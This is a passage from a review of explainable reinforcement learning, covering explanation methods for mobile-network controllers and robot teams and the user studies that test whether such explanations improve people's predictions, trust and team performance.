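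In a concept-based policy, a network first estimates things that people have named, such as whether the fire is out, and the agent chooses its action from these estimates. For a team, the concepts could include what a teammate is doing. Robot 2's explanation could then mention that robot 1 is waiting at the beam, which a tree built on robot 2's own sensor readings can't do. The network's estimates can still be wrong. Chen and colleagues mention work by Zabounidis and colleagues on such policies for teams, but object that defining rules and concepts for each new task takes a lot of work.

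### Controllers in mobile networks

Mobile phone networks are a practical case of distributed control, in which reinforcement learning agents can adjust a base station several times a second. In *EXPLORA*, Fiandrino, Bonati and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that divides 50 blocks of radio capacity among three kinds of traffic: broadband, connected devices and services that can't tolerate delay. The agent also picks one of three scheduling rules for each kind.

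The agent bases its decisions on nine numbers, which another neural network compresses from 90 measurements. SHAP scores for these nine numbers would mean little to a network engineer. EXPLORA instead draws a graph in which each node is an action, labelled with its effects on measures such as transmission speed, and arrows show which action follows which. EXPLORA can also use the graph to replace an action likely to perform badly, which raised the median transmission speed by 4%.

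Duttagupta, Jabbari and colleagues (2025) found these graphs too detailed to read, so in *SymbXRL* they replaced the numbers with logical terms. For example, "inc(users, Q4)" means the number of users has risen into the top quarter of its usual range. For the same agent, EXPLORA's graph could have up to 31,752 nodes, while SymbXRL's could have at most 180.

Much of this reduction comes from describing each kind of traffic separately. The three kinds have 60 possible terms each, which would combine in up to 216,000 ways, although the limit of 50 blocks rules many of them out. The smaller graph therefore has the same gap as a separate tree for each robot, which matters here because the three kinds of traffic compete for the same capacity.

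Duttagupta and colleagues used the descriptions to compare two versions of the agent, one trained to favour broadband and one to favour services that need short delays. The second was only slightly better at keeping delays down, which suggests that changing the weights in the reward wasn't enough to produce the intended behaviour.

SymbXRL can also steer an agent by looking up similar past situations and substituting the action that earned the highest reward. For a second agent, which picks the users to serve at once from a group of seven, this raised the median reward by 12%. The researchers also barred this agent from serving one user for about 500 steps. Deleting that user from the agent's choices lowered the reward, while substituting past actions that had left the user out raised it. These gains show that the records contain better actions than some the agent takes, but neither experiment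 measured whether engineers understood the agent better.

Both methods leave the original network making the decisions and explain them afterwards. They need only the measurements, actions and rewards already in one controller's log, which are much easier to supply than a robot team's joint record. The evidence comes from a network emulator and recorded radio measurements, not from a live network. It also covers one controller at a time, so if neighbouring base stations interfered with each other, an engineer would again have to combine their logs to find out why.

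## Whether explanations help people

Even a one-page policy helps an operator only if she can use it. When she receives an explanation of why robot 2 leaves the fire after ten minutes, researchers can ask whether she likes it, test whether she can now predict when the robot will leave, or measure whether she sends firefighters at the right moment. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, 2025) describes much the same division into satisfaction, comprehension and team performance.

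These measures can give conflicting results. The operator may like an explanation that is wrong, or know exactly when the robot will leave and still send help too late. Conversely, *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) cites an older study in which people ran a simulated industrial process well although they understood it poorly. Shymanski mentions researchers who argue that neither opinion nor understanding is a good predictor of how well a person and an AI system work together, and who therefore recommend measuring joint performance directly.

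### What a rating measures

Many user studies take their rating scales from Hoffman and colleagues. In the version in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), people rate their agreement with seven statements on a five-point scale. The statements are that they know how the system works, and that the explanation is satisfying, detailed enough, complete, helpful for using the system, useful for their goals and informative about the system's accuracy. Boggess and colleagues use seven nearly identical scales in their robot-team studies.

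To develop the scale, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 practitioners which draft statements were essential or useful. Eight volunteers then rated good and bad explanations of familiar technologies, such as a car's cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30, a large difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors. The test suggests that people rate visibly poor explanations low, but it didn't include a fluent, detailed explanation that was false. *Measures for explainable AI* warns that people can feel satisfied when their understanding is flawed.

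Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, accept that ratings can show whether people are likely to adopt an explanation method. But they want researchers to also test its actionability, or its ability to change what people do. The table lists their main measures, with examples from the rescue team.

| Task for the participant | Example | Main drawback |
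|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | Will robot 2 spray or leave? | Reveals little about a plan with hundreds of actions |
| Pick the agent's goal from a list | Is robot 3 looking for casualties or mapping the building? | Someone has to train a separate agent for each goal |
| Predict the next subgoal | Will robot 1 go to the doorway or the beam? | Researchers have no agreed way to determine the true subgoal |
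| Find a change that would alter the action | Would robot 2 stay if the fire were hotter? | A counterfactual explanation may already contain the answer |
| Complete a task with the agents | Do the operator and the robots free the casualty? | They might succeed without any explanation |
| Avoid conflicts with the agents | Do a firefighter and robot 1 block the same doorway? | Conflicts are difficult to measure |

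They also recommend including a group that gets no explanation, because people may do well by guessing or by using what they already know.

### Confident and wrong

People's ratings of an explanation can differ from how well they perform when using it. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play *Ms. Pacman* with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people four types of explanation and asked them to identify the agent's goal from each one. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

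| Explanation | Correct answers | Average confidence (1–5) | Self-rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.56 |
| Forecast of its rewards for the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.94 | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing its next action | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.98 | 3.23 |

People thought they understood the agent about as well from the sentence as from the video, although they gave nearly twice as many correct answers with the video. Those who saw only the sentence were right 20.8% of the time when they felt very confident. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. The reward forecasts helped mainly with the agent that was trying to lose a life, probably because it was the only one with negative rewards.

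The study had no group without explanations, but the sentence comes close to no explanation, since it states only the next action. Gyevnar and Towers suggest using such a sentence as a baseline. Compared with that, only the video helped much, and it works by showing more of the agent's behaviour and leaving people to infer the goal. Participants were recruited from a crowdsourcing site and spent a median of 14 minutes on the whole survey, and some found the explanations confusing. Developers who use such tools every day might do better.

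### Reward bars, saliency maps and clips

Explanations can also improve one kind of understanding without improving another. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested saliency maps and reward bars, which chart a separate Q-value for each part of the reward. They divided 124 students with no training in AI into four groups, which saw saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. The agent played a simple strategy game in which it chose one of four targets to attack, 14 times in all. Each time, the students predicted its choice, then saw what it did and any explanation assigned to their group. At the end, the students described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

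Students who saw both reward bars and saliency maps gave significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither. Across all the groups, reward bars had a clear benefit, while the benefit of saliency maps was not statistically significant. Eight students, all of whom had seen reward bars, noticed a fault in the agent's estimates: it predicted heavy losses from hitting its own side even when it was attacking enemies. A developer would want to know about this fault, which came from random moves the agent made during training.

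The predictions were less encouraging. No group improved over the 14 decisions, and the best group varied with the situation. On three decisions, the students with both kinds of explanation did worst and those with neither did best. Some students with both tried to take everything into account, while those with neither could use a simple rule, such as expecting the agent to attack the weakest enemy. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. The students had eight minutes for most decisions, so an operator with one minute would have more trouble.

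This test was demanding because the students saw the explanation of each decision only after making their prediction. They had to apply what they had learned from earlier decisions to a new one. An operator has to do the same when the robots enter a building that is new to her and to them.

*Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2020) combined saliency maps with video summaries. Participants saw either random clips of Pacman agents or clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with or without saliency maps. They had to pick the better of two agents and describe an agent's strategy. People who saw the chosen clips did better on both tasks and were more satisfied than those who saw random clips. The saliency maps helped participants identify some aspects of the strategy but mostly made no significant difference. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition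 for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* therefore combined summaries with reward bars instead, partly because reward bars show numbers the agent actually uses.

Picking the better agent is a simple use of an explanation. Huber and colleagues also cite a study in which summaries of important states helped people decide when to trust an agent, which is closer to the operator's problem of deciding when to step in.

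### Explanations that read well

People tend to like explanations in ordinary sentences, as Admoni and colleagues found with their written summaries. Zhang and colleagues tested whether such explanations also help people predict an agent's next move. In their study, 29 university students saw situations from the rescue game with a medic and an engineer, predicted the agent's next move, read an explanation and predicted again. A human expert wrote some of the explanations, and a language model wrote the others from either the relevant path through a decision tree or examples of the agent's behaviour.

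The odds of a correct prediction were 4 times as high with the path-based texts as with no explanation, and 14 times as high as with the example-based texts. These figures imply that the example-based texts were worse than no explanation. If people were right half of the time without an explanation, they would be right 80% of the time with the path-based texts and about 22% of the time with the example-based ones. The students nevertheless showed no significant preference for the path-based texts. In interviews, some said they accepted an explanation that didn't fit the agent's strategy because it could have been true of another agent. The students preferred the expert's explanations to the path-based ones, although they predicted about equally well with either.

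Zhang and colleagues also asked the students to mark false statements and bad reasoning. The marks had no significant connection with where the false statements were, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that people can't reliably detect them. The study is too small to establish this. The odds of a mark were an estimated 1.6 times as high for explanations that contained false statements, but the margin of error runs from about 0.3 to 10, so people could be quite good at detecting them or worse than chance. Zhang and colleagues advise preventing false statements at the source and not counting on users to catch them, which is sensible either way.

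Future studies could separate the effect of an explanation's fluency from that of its content by adding a placebic explanation, which has the form of a reason but no useful content, such as "Robot 2 left because it decided to move on."

### Forecasting a course of events

In studies of supervised models, people usually see a new input and predict one output. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found that saliency maps helped people predict how a network would classify new images, but people using the maps were still right only 60.7% of the time. For a Pacman agent, *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) found that saliency maps and plain screenshots helped people equally.

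An operator needs to predict more than one output. If she predicts each of robot 2's actions with 90% accuracy, and her mistakes are independent, she will get ten in a row right only 35% of the time. But she may not need to predict every action, because the robot can reach the beam by several routes. It makes more sense to ask her about events, such as whether the robot will get there before its battery runs low. The right answers are also harder to establish than for a classifier, whose test images usually come with correct labels. Towers and colleagues had to train four agents so that they could ask people about goals that were already known.

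The operator of a team also has to predict who does what and in what order. If any of three robots can do each of four tasks, there are 81 ways to assign the tasks and 24 orders to do them in, or 1,944 combinations. Boggess and colleagues asked directly about who does what and in what order. Zhang and colleagues' game had two agents, but participants predicted only one agent's next move, so the study didn't test whether they understood the team.

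### How strong the evidence on teams is

| Explanation | People | Setting | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts and answers for centralized teams | 116 | Rescue gridworld | Correct answers, ratings |
| Reasons why a plan is infeasible | 88 | Gridworld | Correct answers, ratings |
| Summaries for decentralized teams | 20 | Rescue gridworld | Correct answers, ratings |
| Answers for decentralized teams | 21 | Rescue gridworld | Correct predictions, ratings |
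| Path-based texts | 29 | Rescue gridworld | Correct predictions, preferences |
| EMAI's marks on important agents | 36 | Game replays | Opinions |
| MEASE's descriptions of joint movements | 31 | Game videos | Ratings |
| CEMA's causes of driving decisions | 200 | Simulated driving | Ratings, trust |

The gains in correct answers in the recent studies should not be dismissed just because the studies had only 20 to 36 participants. A study in which 20 people try both methods has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two thirds of a standard deviation, and Boggess and colleagues found larger differences. But a small study can miss a minority whom an explanation misleads. If an explanation misleads one operator in 20, a sample of 20 has a 36% chance of including no such person. Several of the samples also consisted mainly of young people from universities, who may not read a display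 the way an experienced fire officer does.

The comparisons are a bigger weakness. The single-agent methods that Boggess and colleagues adapted for comparison leave out information that many of the questions require. The results therefore show that people need this information, but not which way of presenting it is best. The two studies of decentralized teams also had no group without explanations, and participants could get about half of the yes-or-no questions right by guessing.

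Boggess and colleagues told participants how many questions they had got right before asking them to rate the explanations, so the higher ratings for the new answers may partly reflect people's pleasure at their scores. But participants hardly rated the new summaries higher, even though they knew they had done better with them. Gyevnár and colleagues used a language model to judge AXIS, so their results don't show whether people benefit.

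None of the studies in the table had people make decisions while the agents were running, so the studies can't show whether an operator would withdraw the right robot or take control in time.

Researchers have good reason to use small, artificial tasks, because they know the right answers in advance, as Zhang and colleagues did with their rule-following agents. After a real fire, people may not know for certain why robot 2 left, and then they couldn't grade the explanation. Anderson and colleagues built their own game because *StarCraft II* offers about 10²⁶ possible actions, and people watching such games notice different decisions. Gyevnar and Towers call gridworlds a necessary first step but want the field to move on to settings closer to real use.

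This defence justifies using gridworlds to test whether people have understood an explanation, but it gives no reason to expect the same results in a smoky building where half the logs are missing. It also doesn't explain why the studies lack live decisions, because researchers could study those in a simulator and still know the right answers. For example, they could give robot 2 a fault in half of the missions and let operators take control whenever they thought it necessary. Rerunning each mission without the operator would show whether stepping in had helped. One group could work without explanations, another with accurate ones and a third with fluent but false ones. The researchers would count the casualties rescued, the needless interventions and the time spent reading, since even an accurate explanation could do harm if it took the operator 40 seconds to read.
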